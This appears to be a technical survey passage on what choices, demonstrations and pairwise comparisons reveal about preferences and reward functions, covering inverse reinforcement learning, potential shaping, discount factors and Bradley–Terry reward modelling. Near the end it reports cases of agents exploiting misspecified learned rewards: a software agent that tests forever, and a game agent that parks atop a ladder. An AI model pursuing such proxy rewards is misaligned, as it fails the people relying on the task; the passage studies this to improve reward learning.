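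A complete log can also mislead. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) studies people who pick their favourite among the options they notice. Someone who reads only the first page of search results hasn't rejected anything on the second page. If the analyst knows nothing about what people notice, any choices are consistent with any ranking, since a person may have noticed only the option they picked.

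Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore add the assumption that removing an option the person had not noticed doesn't change which others they notice. Suppose an evaluator picks K from a menu of K, L and M, but picks M when L is removed. Removing L changed the choice, so the evaluator must have noticed L. They still picked K over it, so they prefer K to L.

M's position in the ranking may remain unknown. Suppose the same evaluator picks K from K and L, and L from L and M. The evaluator may like M most and have overlooked it whenever L was present, or like M least and have overlooked K when only K and M were on offer. Both accounts fit all four choices, and K ranks above L in both.

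Ignoring attention can reverse the ranking inferred from someone's choices. In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a supermarket customer prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to S, but looks only in the first aisle, which holds two products. R and S go there whenever they are in stock, P goes there only if space remains, and the boxes of Q and S are too big to fit there together.

| In stock | In the first aisle | Customer buys | What the change in choice reveals |
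|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R, S | R, S | R | |
| P, Q, R | Q, R | Q | Removing S changed the choice from R, so R is better than S |
| P, Q | P, Q | P | Removing R changed the choice from Q, so Q is better than R |

The menu changes show that the customer prefers Q to R and R to S, and therefore Q to S. Yet the customer never buys Q while S is in stock, and buys S when only Q and S are available. An analyst who assumed that the customer considers every available option would wrongly conclude that the customer prefers S.

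This method can infer preferences only from choices that look inconsistent. If an evaluator's choices satisfy the weak axiom, removing an unchosen option never changes the choice, so the method reveals no preferences. Consistent choices could come from a careful evaluator with a stable ranking or from one who never read past the option they picked.

The assumption about attention can also fail. A hurried evaluator might skip two answers in a list of five, then read one of them when the other is removed. Choices can also change for reasons other than attention. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that when adding a poor option makes people switch to a similar but better one, the poor option may have given them a reason to choose the better one.

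Developers can avoid much of this by finding out what evaluators looked at. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest using eye-tracking and online browsing records. They also point out that if people always consider at least two options, their choices reveal the whole ranking, because they then consider both options on any menu of two. An interface could show two answers at a time and accept a verdict only after the evaluator has opened both, though the evaluator might still open an answer without reading it.

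The choice of pairs limits what the developer can learn. Suppose a developer has three answers from an old model and three from a new one, and evaluators compare answers only within each set. Their choices give a complete ranking of each set but no information about the nine mixed pairs, however many evaluators there are. The developer could add a comparison between the worst new answer and the best old one. If the new answer wins, the results for the other eight mixed pairs follow by transitivity, but if it loses, those eight are still unknown and the developer has to ask about more of them.

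## What demonstrations reveal about a reward function

What Dana bought on Monday didn't change what she could buy on Tuesday. But in a demonstration, each action affects which situations come next. A driver who turns onto a slow side road may like the scenery, or may be avoiding a traffic jam further on. To learn a reward function from demonstrations, we have to separate what people enjoy now from what they expect later, and we can't do that using demonstrations from a single environment without further assumptions.

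### Two fields, one model

The two derivations of the softmax rule, from passing tastes and from a preference for randomising, both extend to choices with later consequences. In dynamic discrete choice, each passing taste is a random draw from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. In entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning, people instead get a bonus proportional to their policy's *entropy*, a standard measure of randomness.

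Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that these are the same model. The link between them is the average size of the passing taste behind each choice. People take an action they rarely choose only when it happens to appeal strongly, and for Gumbel draws the average taste behind an action chosen with probability *p* is −log *p*. Someone who splits evenly between two actions therefore gains 0.69 on average by following today's tastes. The entropy of an even split is also 0.69, because entropy is the average of −log *p* over the actions. Both descriptions lead to the same three equations:

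*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × (average of *V* over the next states)

*V*(*s*) = log(sum of exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) over all the actions)

log(probability of *a* in *s*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and γ is the discount factor. *Q* is the long-run value of taking that action and then continuing, and *V* is the value of being in the state before choosing an action.

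The proof assumes that the taste draws are independent, average zero and have a standard spread, and that the entropy bonus has a weight of one. Any given reward function then gives each sequence of states and actions the same probability in one model as in the other. Any proof in one field about what demonstrations identify therefore also holds in the other field.

This equivalence does not hold for some methods. Rawat and Rust note that an early Bayesian method from 2007 also uses softmax probabilities, but it treats departures from the best action as errors and calculates future value as if the person will always choose the best action from then on.

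### Why the reward stays undetermined

If we compare two actions in the same state, *V* cancels out of the third equation. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities then equals the difference in their long-run values. If a driver takes the side road 73% of the time and the main road 27%, the side road is worth 1 more in the long run. But the driver's choices don't show how much of that difference comes from the scenery and how much from arriving earlier.

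Combining the first and third equations gives a formula for the reward:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = log(probability of *a* in *s*) + *V*(*s*) − γ × (average of *V* over the next states)

We know the probabilities from the demonstrations, but not *V*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that whatever values we choose for *V*, the formula returns a reward function that reproduces the behaviour exactly. This is because the formula makes *Q* equal to log(probability) + *V*(*s*). The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the second equation holds for any choice of *V*.

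For example, we could set *V* to zero everywhere. The reward for each action is then the logarithm of its probability, and planning ahead gains nothing. This reward function would fit a chess player's moves as well as a desire to win does, but it would mean that the player simply liked making those moves.

The shortfall is the same as for the landowners. With *n* states and *k* actions, demonstrations provide only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers to determine *n* × *k* rewards, which leaves *n* unknowns, one for the value of each state.

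Economists had reached similar conclusions earlier. As Abbring and Daljord (2019) recount in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone do not identify the discount factor. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed that an analyst can pick any discount factor, set the rewards of one reference action, and find rewards for the other actions that fit any record of choices perfectly. Magnac and Thesmar also assumed that the distribution of passing tastes was known, because choices do not identify it either.

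Kang also cites a more encouraging result. Once the discount factor and the transition probabilities are fixed, two reward functions produce the same choices only if they differ by potential shaping. Many reward functions therefore still fit the same choices, but they differ from one another in a known way.

### An example of potential shaping

Suppose Eli decides each month whether to have a subscription. If he is unsubscribed, he can stay out or join, and if subscribed, he can renew or cancel. He doesn't care either way, so his true reward is always zero. His discount factor is 0.9, and under the softmax rule he chooses each option half the time.

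To apply potential shaping, let the value attached to each state, its *potential*, be 0 when Eli is unsubscribed and 10 when he is subscribed. Each reward then changes by the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

| Action | True reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Join | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Renew | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |
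| Cancel | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |

The altered rewards describe a very different person, who enjoys the novelty of joining, finds the service mildly annoying every month after that, and hates the phone call he must make to cancel. Yet every plan that starts unsubscribed is still worth 0 in total. If he joins and renews forever, the discounted annoyance adds up to 9 and cancels out the novelty. If he joins and cancels a month later, the phone call's −10 is discounted to 0.9 × −10 = −9, which also cancels out the novelty. Every plan that starts subscribed is worth −10, so he has no reason to prefer one option there either. Even after watching his monthly decisions for years, we could not distinguish him from someone who doesn't care.

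A less patient person would behave differently under the two reward functions. At a discount factor of 0.5, later annoyances count for much less, so the altered rewards make joining and renewing forever worth 9 − 1 = 8. Under the softmax rule, someone with these rewards would join 98% of the time, while someone who doesn't care would still join half the time.

### How the ambiguity depends on the demonstrator

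Skalse and colleagues work out the full ambiguity when rewards can also depend on which state comes next. For a demonstrator who follows the softmax rule, three kinds of change leave the demonstrations as they are:

- potential shaping;
- moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average, as with the robot and the two rooms;
- any change to the reward for steps that nobody could reach from the starting states.

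The Bayesian method that treats departures from the best action as errors has the same ambiguity.

A perfect maximiser's demonstrations are more ambiguous. They show which actions are best but not by how much. If Eli always joined, his reward for joining could be 1 or 1,000. Even a reward of zero everywhere would fit, because every action would then be optimal. Skalse and colleagues exclude that case by assuming the demonstrator sometimes takes each optimal action. A perfect maximiser may also avoid whole regions of the environment. A careful driver never skids, so the driver's trips show that skidding on purpose was not worth it, but almost nothing about how much worse one skid is than another. The ambiguity grows if nobody knows how rational the demonstrator is.

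A developer who only wants a policy that is optimal in the same environment doesn't need to identify the true reward function, because every reward function that fits a maximiser's choices in all states has the same optimal policies there. Rawat and Rust report that a model of Pittsburgh taxi drivers correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a test sample. The model could do this without the drivers' true rewards.

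### Setting one action's reward to zero

Economists usually remove the ambiguity as in the car example, by setting the reward of one *anchor action* in each state to a known value, typically zero. Kang's proof shows why this works. With a reward of zero for the anchor action, the reward formula becomes

*V*(*s*) = γ × (average of *V* after the anchor action) − log(probability of the anchor action).

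Each state gives one such equation and one unknown, and the equations have exactly one solution because the discount factor is below one. Once we know *V*, the reward formula gives the rewards of all the other actions.

Suppose Eli's anchor action is to leave things as they are, by staying out or by renewing. He does this half the time in both states, so *V* = 0.9 × *V* + 0.69. This makes *V* 6.9 in both states, and every reward comes out as zero. That is correct if Eli doesn't care. If he has the altered rewards, the answer is wrong, because his reward for renewing is −1, but the model still fits all his choices.

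Kang calls the anchor assumption "a normalization, not a restriction". Whether that is right depends on what the model is used for. Under the assumption, the model can still fit any pattern of choices in the data already collected, but its predictions about new conditions can change, as they did for the car owner.

If the anchor's true reward is the same in every state, setting it to zero shifts all rewards by the same amount, which doesn't change behaviour in any environment. If it varies from state to state, the error is a potential shaping term, and predictions can fail if the consequences of actions change.

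Suppose the company starts letting half of all renewed subscriptions lapse each month, which spares those customers the phone call. Someone with the altered rewards can now enjoy the novelty, put up with the annoyance for about two months on average, and leave for free. Joining once is worth about 7.4, and under the softmax rule he would join 94% of the time, while the anchored model still predicts 50%.

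### Using a learned reward in a new environment

The 94% figure assumes that Eli dislikes the phone call itself. If he dislikes losing the subscription instead, a lapse carries the same penalty of 10, and he goes back to joining half the time. We can't tell from his past choices which he dislikes, because until now he could only lose the subscription by making the call.

The same problem explains an apparent disagreement about potential shaping. Rawat and Rust point out that shaped rewards can predict different behaviour in a new environment, while Skalse and colleagues describe shaping as preserving optimal policies in every environment. Rawat and Rust define rewards over states and actions, so their shaping term averages over the next states in the old environment and can be wrong when the transition probabilities change. Skalse and colleagues also include the next state in the reward,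 so their shaping term stays correct under new transition probabilities. Even then, shaping preserves optimal policies only if the discount factor stays the same.

Rewards that depend on the next state have a worse problem. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal chance, and demonstrations show that its average reward is 5. A reward of 5 for each outcome fits, but so do rewards of 4,755 for X and −4,745 for Y. If the chance of X rises to 51%, the average stays at 5 in the first case but rises to 100 in the second.

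Skalse and colleagues' transfer theorem generalises this example to any two environments. It concerns each action, in each state, for which the chances of the next state differ between the two. Whatever average rewards one picks for these actions in the second environment, some reward function gives exactly those averages and fits the data from the first environment perfectly. The theorem covers demonstrations from softmax agents and perfect maximisers, and any other data that one could calculate from long-run values.

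The theorem assumes that rewards can be arbitrarily large and can depend on the next state. If the rewards in the example had to lie between 0 and 10, the new average could only be between 4.9 and 5.1, so a developer who can defend such limits can worry much less about small changes. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, reward can't be shifted between outcomes. Potential shaping is still possible in that case, however, and it can ruin a prediction by itself, as it did in the anchored model.

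### Demonstrations under different conditions

A developer can remove much of this ambiguity by watching people with the same rewards act under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of demonstrations identify the reward function, up to a constant added to every reward, if the environments or the discount factors differ enough. Each set gives a formula for the rewards with its own unknown state values. Since the rewards are the same, the two formulas must agree for every action in every state. With *n* states and *k* actions, this gives *n* × *k* equations for 2*n* unknown state values.

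Some of these equations may follow from others, so counting them isn't enough. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn "differ enough" into a test that a developer can run. They put the coefficients of the equations into a matrix and calculate its *rank*, the number of independent equations. No demonstrations can reveal a constant added to every reward, so the rank can be at most 2*n* − 1. The reward function is identified, apart from that constant, if and only if the rank is 2*n* − 1.

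Suppose we observe Eli at a discount factor of 0.9 and a second person with the same rewards at 0.5. Two states and two actions give four equations and four unknowns. One equation follows from the other three, so the rank is 3, which is what the test requires. If both people split their choices evenly, their behavior rules out the altered rewards. The difference in patience helps here because Eli's actions determine which state comes next. If nothing he did affected whether he was subscribed the next month, the second person's choices would add no information.

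The test uses only transition probabilities and discount factors, so a developer can run it before collecting any demonstrations. Rolland and colleagues tried it on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was always 35, the maximum. The rank also reached its maximum in a 100-square grid where they changed only how often the demonstrator slipped onto a neighbouring square.

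Real environments may be less varied than random ones, and small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can make two equations look independent when they are not. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter version of the test that allows for such errors. Cao and colleagues point out that if the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

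Some rewards can't be inferred from demonstrations, however many environments one adds. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state changes independently of the demonstrator's actions. For example, if office workers can't control the temperature of their building, their dislike of cold days lowers the value of all their plans equally, so it never affects what they do. Failing to learn this dislike makes no difference to predictions of their behavior as long as the temperature stays outside their control. But it would matter to a developer who wanted to use the learned reward function to run the thermostat.

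Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh drew a similar distinction in 2016. They called ambiguity *representational* if it would remain in every possible environment, like the choice of a zero point, and *experimental* if observing behaviour in another environment could remove it. Cao and colleagues report that, in Amin and Singh's setting, demonstrations in suitably chosen environments identify rewards that depend only on the state, except for their zero point and unit. The unit stays unknown because the demonstrators in that setting do not follow the softmax rule, under which the randomness of their choices would reveal the scale.

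Developers may not need the whole reward function to predict behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that demonstrations from two environments are enough to find the best policy in a third if demonstrations from the third would reveal nothing more about the rewards. They tested this in a grid where wind from four directions pushed the demonstrators. The wind made it impossible to identify the rewards fully, but after four demonstrators had faced different wind patterns, a fifth added no information. A policy trained on the learned rewards was then optimal under wind patterns that no demonstrator had faced.

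Another option is to assume more about the reward. In a model of company investment with 400 states, two environments gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment. With that assumption, the same two environments identified the reward exactly. The assumption could be wrong, since investors may care about something else.

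All these results for several environments assume that rewards depend only on the state and action, and that the discount factors are known. If rewards also depend on the next state, there are many more unknowns, and two environments will usually be too few to determine them.

### Measuring patience

Economists often measure someone's discount factor by looking for something that changes future payoffs without changing present ones. Abbring and Daljord discuss an American prescription-drug plan under which patients paid 25% of the cost until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full price until it reached $5,726. A patient who plans ahead would cut back as spending approaches $2,510, while one who ignores the future would cut back only after crossing that threshold. If a prescription is equally useful at two levels of past spending below $2,510, any difference in how often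 patients fill it must come from their concern for later costs.

Abbring and Daljord show that such a comparison generally narrows the discount factor to a short list of values, although many researchers had assumed it identifies a single one. They give an example with three states and two actions in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices. People's response to a future change depends on how much they care about the future and how much is at stake there, and the estimate of what is at stake depends on the discount factor. A low discount factor with large estimated stakes can therefore fit the same choices as a high one with small stakes.

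The list shrinks to one when an action wipes out the effects of earlier choices. For example, if you replace your car next year, you will be in the same position then whether or not you replace it this year.

*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) shows that assumptions about the shape of the reward function, such as that a crop pays more when market conditions are better, can narrow down the discount factor without an anchor action. Hao and colleagues applied the method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For fields where farmers planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, the discount factor lay between 0.681 and 0.848. Most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99, which would be wrong for these fields if the shape assumption holds.

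A single discount factor may also fail to describe how people weigh the future. In an example from the economist Richard Thaler, people who would take one apple today over two tomorrow often prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. Economists model this with a *present-bias factor* that reduces the weight of everything after today, on top of ordinary discounting. With a present-bias factor of 0.7 and a monthly discount factor of 0.9, next month counts for 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and the month after for 0.57.

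*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020; online 2025) shows that two suitable comparisons usually identify both factors. Estimating them is much harder. With factors of 0.75 and 0.84, next month would still count for 0.63 and the month after for 0.53, so the two people would act almost alike. Abbring and colleagues find that data can give a precise estimate of the product of the two factors but imprecise estimates of each one. The analysis also assumes that people foresee their own future bias.

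Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for reversals like the one with the apples, or for people who restrict their own future choices, for example by locking away savings. To find out whether someone's late-night scrolling reflects impatience or a bias they would like to overcome, a developer could offer to let them set a time limit in advance, which would help much more than collecting more records of the scrolling.

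### Recent estimation methods

Recent work has made reward functions much easier to estimate. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that is up to a thousand times faster than earlier ones and can represent rewards with neural networks. In 2025 Adusumilli and Eckardt published a method that uses observed steps without first estimating the transition probabilities. Kang and colleagues introduced GLADIUS the same year. It doesn't need those probabilities either, and its estimates provably converge to the right answer if the neural networks are flexible enough. But GLADIUS still needs an anchor action, because a faster or more flexible estimator doesn't shrink the identified set.

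Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, introduced in 2018, is designed to separate the reward from the potential. It trains a network to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from those of a policy still in training, and the network's score has separate terms for the reward and the potentials. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained by pure imitation failed completely, but the robot developed a new crawling gait using the reward learned by the adversarial method.

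Kang shows that this separation is guaranteed only if rewards depend on the state alone, actions have deterministic results, the states are sufficiently connected, and training reaches an exact equilibrium. Otherwise, the ambiguity can return.

In 2026 Lee and colleagues adapted the adversarial method to people reading serial fiction, where rewards depend on actions and these conditions do not hold. Their model estimates from each chapter's text how much readers value continuing. To identify the rewards, they assume that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero, whatever the chapter. Rawat and Rust consider this a credible anchor, and it is easier to defend than most because a reader who leaves has no further decisions to make. But someone who stops at a cliffhanger may feel worse than someone who stops after a happy ending. If so, the anchor's reward varies from state to state, and the model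 would fit the reading records just as well.

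## What comparisons between two outputs reveal

Evaluators compared answers from an old model and a new one. The worst new answer lost to the best old one, which left the answers in the other eight old–new pairs unranked, assuming evaluators always pick the better answer. If evaluators sometimes make mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry model assumes, comparing that same pair can be enough to rank the answers in the other eight.

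Suppose that one evaluator, or several who agree, judges each pair many times. Within each set, the better of two neighbouring answers wins 73% of the time. The worst new answer beats the best old one 27% of the time. The model converts a winning share *p* into a gap between two scores:

gap = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A share of 73% means a gap of 1, and 27% means a gap of −1. If the old answers score 0, 1 and 2, the new ones must score 1, 2 and 3, and the developer can predict the result of every mixed pair.

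### Why mistakes are informative

Mistakes add cardinal information (how much better one answer is than the other) only if they become rarer as that difference grows. Someone who presses the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the answers, would pick the better one in 90% of trials for every pair, so their choices would reveal only which answer is better.

The quality gap inferred from a win rate also depends on the assumed form of the noise. Suppose the better answer wins 73% of the time in one pair and 99.99% in another. The second gap is about nine times the first under the Bradley–Terry model, but about six times under the probit model, which assumes normally distributed noise. A developer could try to test which model is right with a chain of answers. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A should beat C 88% of the time under Bradley–Terry and 89% under probit.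 Telling those two rates apart would take thousands of judgments on the same pair.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that large-scale training usually has only one answer per comparison. One answer can't show how often an output would win, so any information about the size of the gap between two outputs has to come from the reward model generalising across similar pairs.

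Skalse and colleagues work out what unlimited comparisons leave open when evaluators judge trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, by their total discounted reward:

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and rewards for unreachable steps |
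| Noiseless choices between lotteries over complete runs | The same, plus the unit of measurement |
| Noiseless comparisons of any two stretches | At least the unit and the rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the rewards in order and leaves zero at zero |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | At least everything that lotteries leave open |

The result in the first row is so strong because "any two stretches" includes a single step and an empty stretch. The empty stretch has a reward of zero, so if evaluators prefer a step to nothing 73% of the time, the step's reward is 1. The noisy results assume that the developer already knows how noisy the evaluators are and sees them compare each pair many times. Lotteries provide cardinal information without relying on evaluators' mistakes, because the developer sets the odds.

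As with Ana and Ben, a ranking without noise may not identify the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) has an example in which a safe action gives 0 and a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 or win a prize. Prizes of 9 and 11 produce the same ranking of outcomes, but the risky action is better on average only when the prize is 11.

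Noise in the evaluator's choices solves this problem in theory, but an evaluator who follows the Bradley–Terry model would wrongly prefer 0 to the prize only about once in 8,000 trials if the prize is worth 9, and once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. It would take far fewer comparisons to compare outcomes that are only a point or two apart and add up the gaps, or to ask about the gamble directly.

### Scale and noise

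Noisier choices can offset a wider gap between two outputs' scores. If one output wins 88% of comparisons, the gap could be 2 with the standard amount of noise, or 4 with twice as much. For one evaluator with a constant level of noise, the choice of unit for the scores is harmless, because doubling every score doesn't change which answer or gamble is best.

Assuming that judgments are equally noisy across questions matters when some questions are harder to judge than others. Suppose the better of two emails wins 88% of the time and the better of two mathematical proofs wins 73%. The emails may differ more in quality, or the evaluator may struggle to follow the proofs. A reward model fitted under this assumption will score the proofs as closer in quality, and a developer who uses it to divide effort between the two tasks may put too little into proofs.

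Gambles can also help here. The developer could have the evaluator choose between the better email with the worse proof, and the worse email with some chance of the better proof. The developer could then vary that chance until the evaluator picks each option half the time. If the noise is symmetric, the chance at which this happens doesn't depend on how noisy the choices are.

### Whether any answer is good enough

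Evaluators normally compare two answers to the same prompt. These comparisons depend only on the difference between the answers' scores, so scores of 2 and 1 fit them exactly as well as scores of −1 and −2. Each prompt's scores therefore include an added constant that the comparisons can't determine, and it can differ from prompt to prompt.

A developer who only wants the model to give the best answer to each prompt can ignore these constants. But they matter if the model has to decide whether to answer at all, or if the developer wants to discard every answer below some standard. Collecting more comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't show whether the preferred answer was excellent or just the less harmful of two bad ones.

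One remedy is to let evaluators reject both answers. Suppose they use this option when they would rather have no answer, and we set the score of no answer to zero. The softmax rule then predicts these choices:

| Scores of the two answers | Picks the first | Picks the second | Rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| −1 and −2 | 24% | 9% | 67% |

In both rows, the first answer wins 73% of the trials in which the evaluator picks one, so only the rejections distinguish good answers from bad ones. The option to reject both plays the same role as the empty stretch of behaviour in Skalse and colleagues' results. Like anchor actions, it requires an assumption: setting "no answer" to zero for every prompt treats going without an answer as equally good or bad each time. But someone asking for a joke can do without one more easily than someone asking how to treat a burn.

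Evaluators could instead compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another, which links the two prompts' constants. For 1,000 prompts, 999 well-chosen comparisons of this kind would leave one constant shared by all of them. The developer would then know which prompts the model handles better, but still not whether its best answers are acceptable. Evaluators might also favour the answer to the more important question, so the instructions would need to specify whether importance counts.

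Tasks with many steps have a similar problem. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. If evaluators compare clips of equal length by total reward, a reward of +1 per step fits their choices equally well, but a robot trained on it would avoid the goal to keep collecting points. Comparing clips of different lengths can distinguish the two rewards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that adding pairs that help with this problem produced near-optimal behaviour more often in every dataset tested.

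### When one score per answer is not enough

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a single score. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the data instead. They show that a comparison dataset encodes, for each prompt and each pair of answers compared, the share of comparisons that each answer wins. Scores can represent those shares if and only if we can give each answer a positive number so that the odds of one answer beating another equal the ratio of their numbers.

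This condition restricts the odds among three answers. If A beats B by odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A must beat C by 9 to 1. If C instead beats A by 3 to 1, perhaps because the evaluator notices a different strength in each pair, no set of scores fits all three results.

Training still produces scores in such cases. Pukdee and colleagues prove that these are the scores whose predicted shares are closest to the true shares, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart probabilities are. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so the scores depend on the developer's choice of pairs. If all three pairs in the cycle appear equally often, A, B and C get the same score. If the developer never compares C with A, the model ranks A first and predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, when the true share is 25%. If the developer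 instead never compares A with B, the model ranks B first.

A good fit to the Bradley–Terry model doesn't guarantee that the scores reflect anyone's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that scores can represent the data whenever the winning and losing answers to each prompt come from separate, independent sources. Each answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. For example, a developer could label every answer from a strong model as the winner and every answer from a weak model as the loser, without asking anyone which answer is better. The model would fit perfectly, but the scores would measure how typical each answer is of the strong model compared with the weak one.

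Even when the model is correct, some datasets make the scores much easier to estimate than others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors. The first is the *margin*, the true gap between two answers, since a small error in the scores won't reverse a large gap. The second is *connectivity*, which measures how well the comparisons determine score differences across the whole set of answers. It is zero if evaluators compare old answers only with old ones and new answers only with new ones. Comparing one old answer with one new answer is enough to identify all the gaps, but any error in that pair's winning share affects every prediction between an old and a new answer.

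In simulations with 16 possible answers, drawing the losing answers mostly from the very worst or the very best reduced connectivity, and low connectivity went with poor accuracy. Choosing comparisons to increase connectivity improved accuracy when the margins were large, but didn't help when they were tiny. This method requires knowing the true scores in advance, so a developer could only approximate it, for example with scores from a pilot.

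### Reward so far or future prospects

Developers who train robots or game-playing systems often ask evaluators to compare short clips. The standard model of evaluators' choices assumes that they choose the clip with the higher total reward, but they may also consider what will happen next. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, though most people would presumably prefer the second.

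Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, or how far the actions fell short of the best available. They prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the optimal policies, even if evaluators make no mistakes. In a delivery game, regret predicted crowdworkers' choices better than total reward did.

This model assumes that evaluators know which actions are best. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that people instead add up the rewards in the clip and their own estimate of what will follow from its final state. The developer then has to learn both the rewards and these estimates of future prospects. The table shows whether unlimited comparisons would lead to a reward function that matches the evaluator's goals:

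| What evaluators judge | Developer assumes reward so far | Developer assumes regret | Developer assumes reward plus prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward so far | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret | If their beliefs are correct | If their beliefs are correct | If their beliefs are correct |
| Reward plus prospects | Not in general | Not in general | Yes |

Assuming reward plus prospects is the safest choice because it includes the reward-so-far assumption as the special case where all the estimated prospects are zero. The extra flexibility slows learning. In a grid of 25 squares, Marklund and Van Roy needed about 15,000 simulated comparisons to estimate the rewards accurately.

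Ignoring the weight evaluators give to future prospects can be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers evaluators who compare single steps from the same state and take prospects into account, while the developer assumes they judge only the reward so far. If the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward for each state equals its long-run value plus a constant, so the system treats being in a promising position as an end in itself.

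Suppose a software agent repeats a cycle of 98 routine steps worth 0, one testing step worth −1, and one release step worth 1,000. It earns about 10 per step. Evaluators like to see testing because a release comes next, so suppose the learned reward for testing is 50. By the learned reward, an agent that tests forever would earn 50 per step, while one that keeps releasing software would earn 10.5. By the true reward, the agent that only tests would lose 1 per step. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a real case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must climb a ladder to reach a key. A system trained on human comparisons climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

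Mistaking regret for reward does less damage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error, in which the learned reward for each action is the negative of its regret. The best actions get zero and all others get less, so maximising the learned reward still selects the best actions in that environment, provided that no constant is added to the reward at each step. The testing agent would gain nothing by staying where it is, because regret depends on how much an action worsens its prospects, not on how good they already are.

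Developers can avoid much of the ambiguity by comparing clips that start and end in the same states, because the prospects are then equal and cancel out. Marklund and Van Roy found that a shared final state made learning faster, especially when prospects strongly influenced choices. If there is no discounting, developers can't detect potential shaping from these pairs, since shaping adds the same amount to both clips, but it doesn't change the best policy in that environment. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests another approach, training evaluators or rewording the question they are asked so that they judge by the standard the developer has assumed.

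### Response times

Even a clear majority of choices doesn't show which answer an evaluator prefers without some assumption about noise. Suppose an evaluator's impressions vary, favoring answer X by 1 point on 60% of occasions and answer Y by 2 points on the other 40%. The evaluator chooses X more often but rates Y 0.2 points higher on average. The Bradley–Terry model excludes this case by assuming that the noise is symmetric.

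Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, show that response times can replace that assumption. People usually decide faster when the difference between two options is larger, so this evaluator would pick Y quickly and X slowly. Suppose that, whatever time limit we choose, at least as many trials have ended in X as in Y within that limit. They prove that X is then at least as good as Y on average, whatever the shape of the noise, as long as larger differences lead to faster choices. The evaluator in the example fails this test because the fastest choices all favour Y.

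If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two answers, X and Y, that evaluators have compared only with a third, Z. If evaluators prefer Z to both but take longer to choose it over X than over Y, X is closer to Z in quality and therefore better than Y. Average times can mislead here, so the method uses a percentile of the response times that depends on how often evaluators choose Z.

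Under stronger assumptions, response times can measure the size of a preference. In the *drift-diffusion model*, widely used in psychology, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the gap in value between two options, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one of them. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) point out in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that the model reduces to Bradley–Terry if we ignore the times. A choice share of 88% could come from a gap of 1 and a threshold of 1, or from a gap of 0.5 and a more cautious evaluator with a threshold of 2. The cautious evaluator would take four times as long on average, so response times distinguish the two cases. They still don't provide an absolute unit, because doubling the gap, the threshold and the fluctuations together would change neither the choices nor the times.

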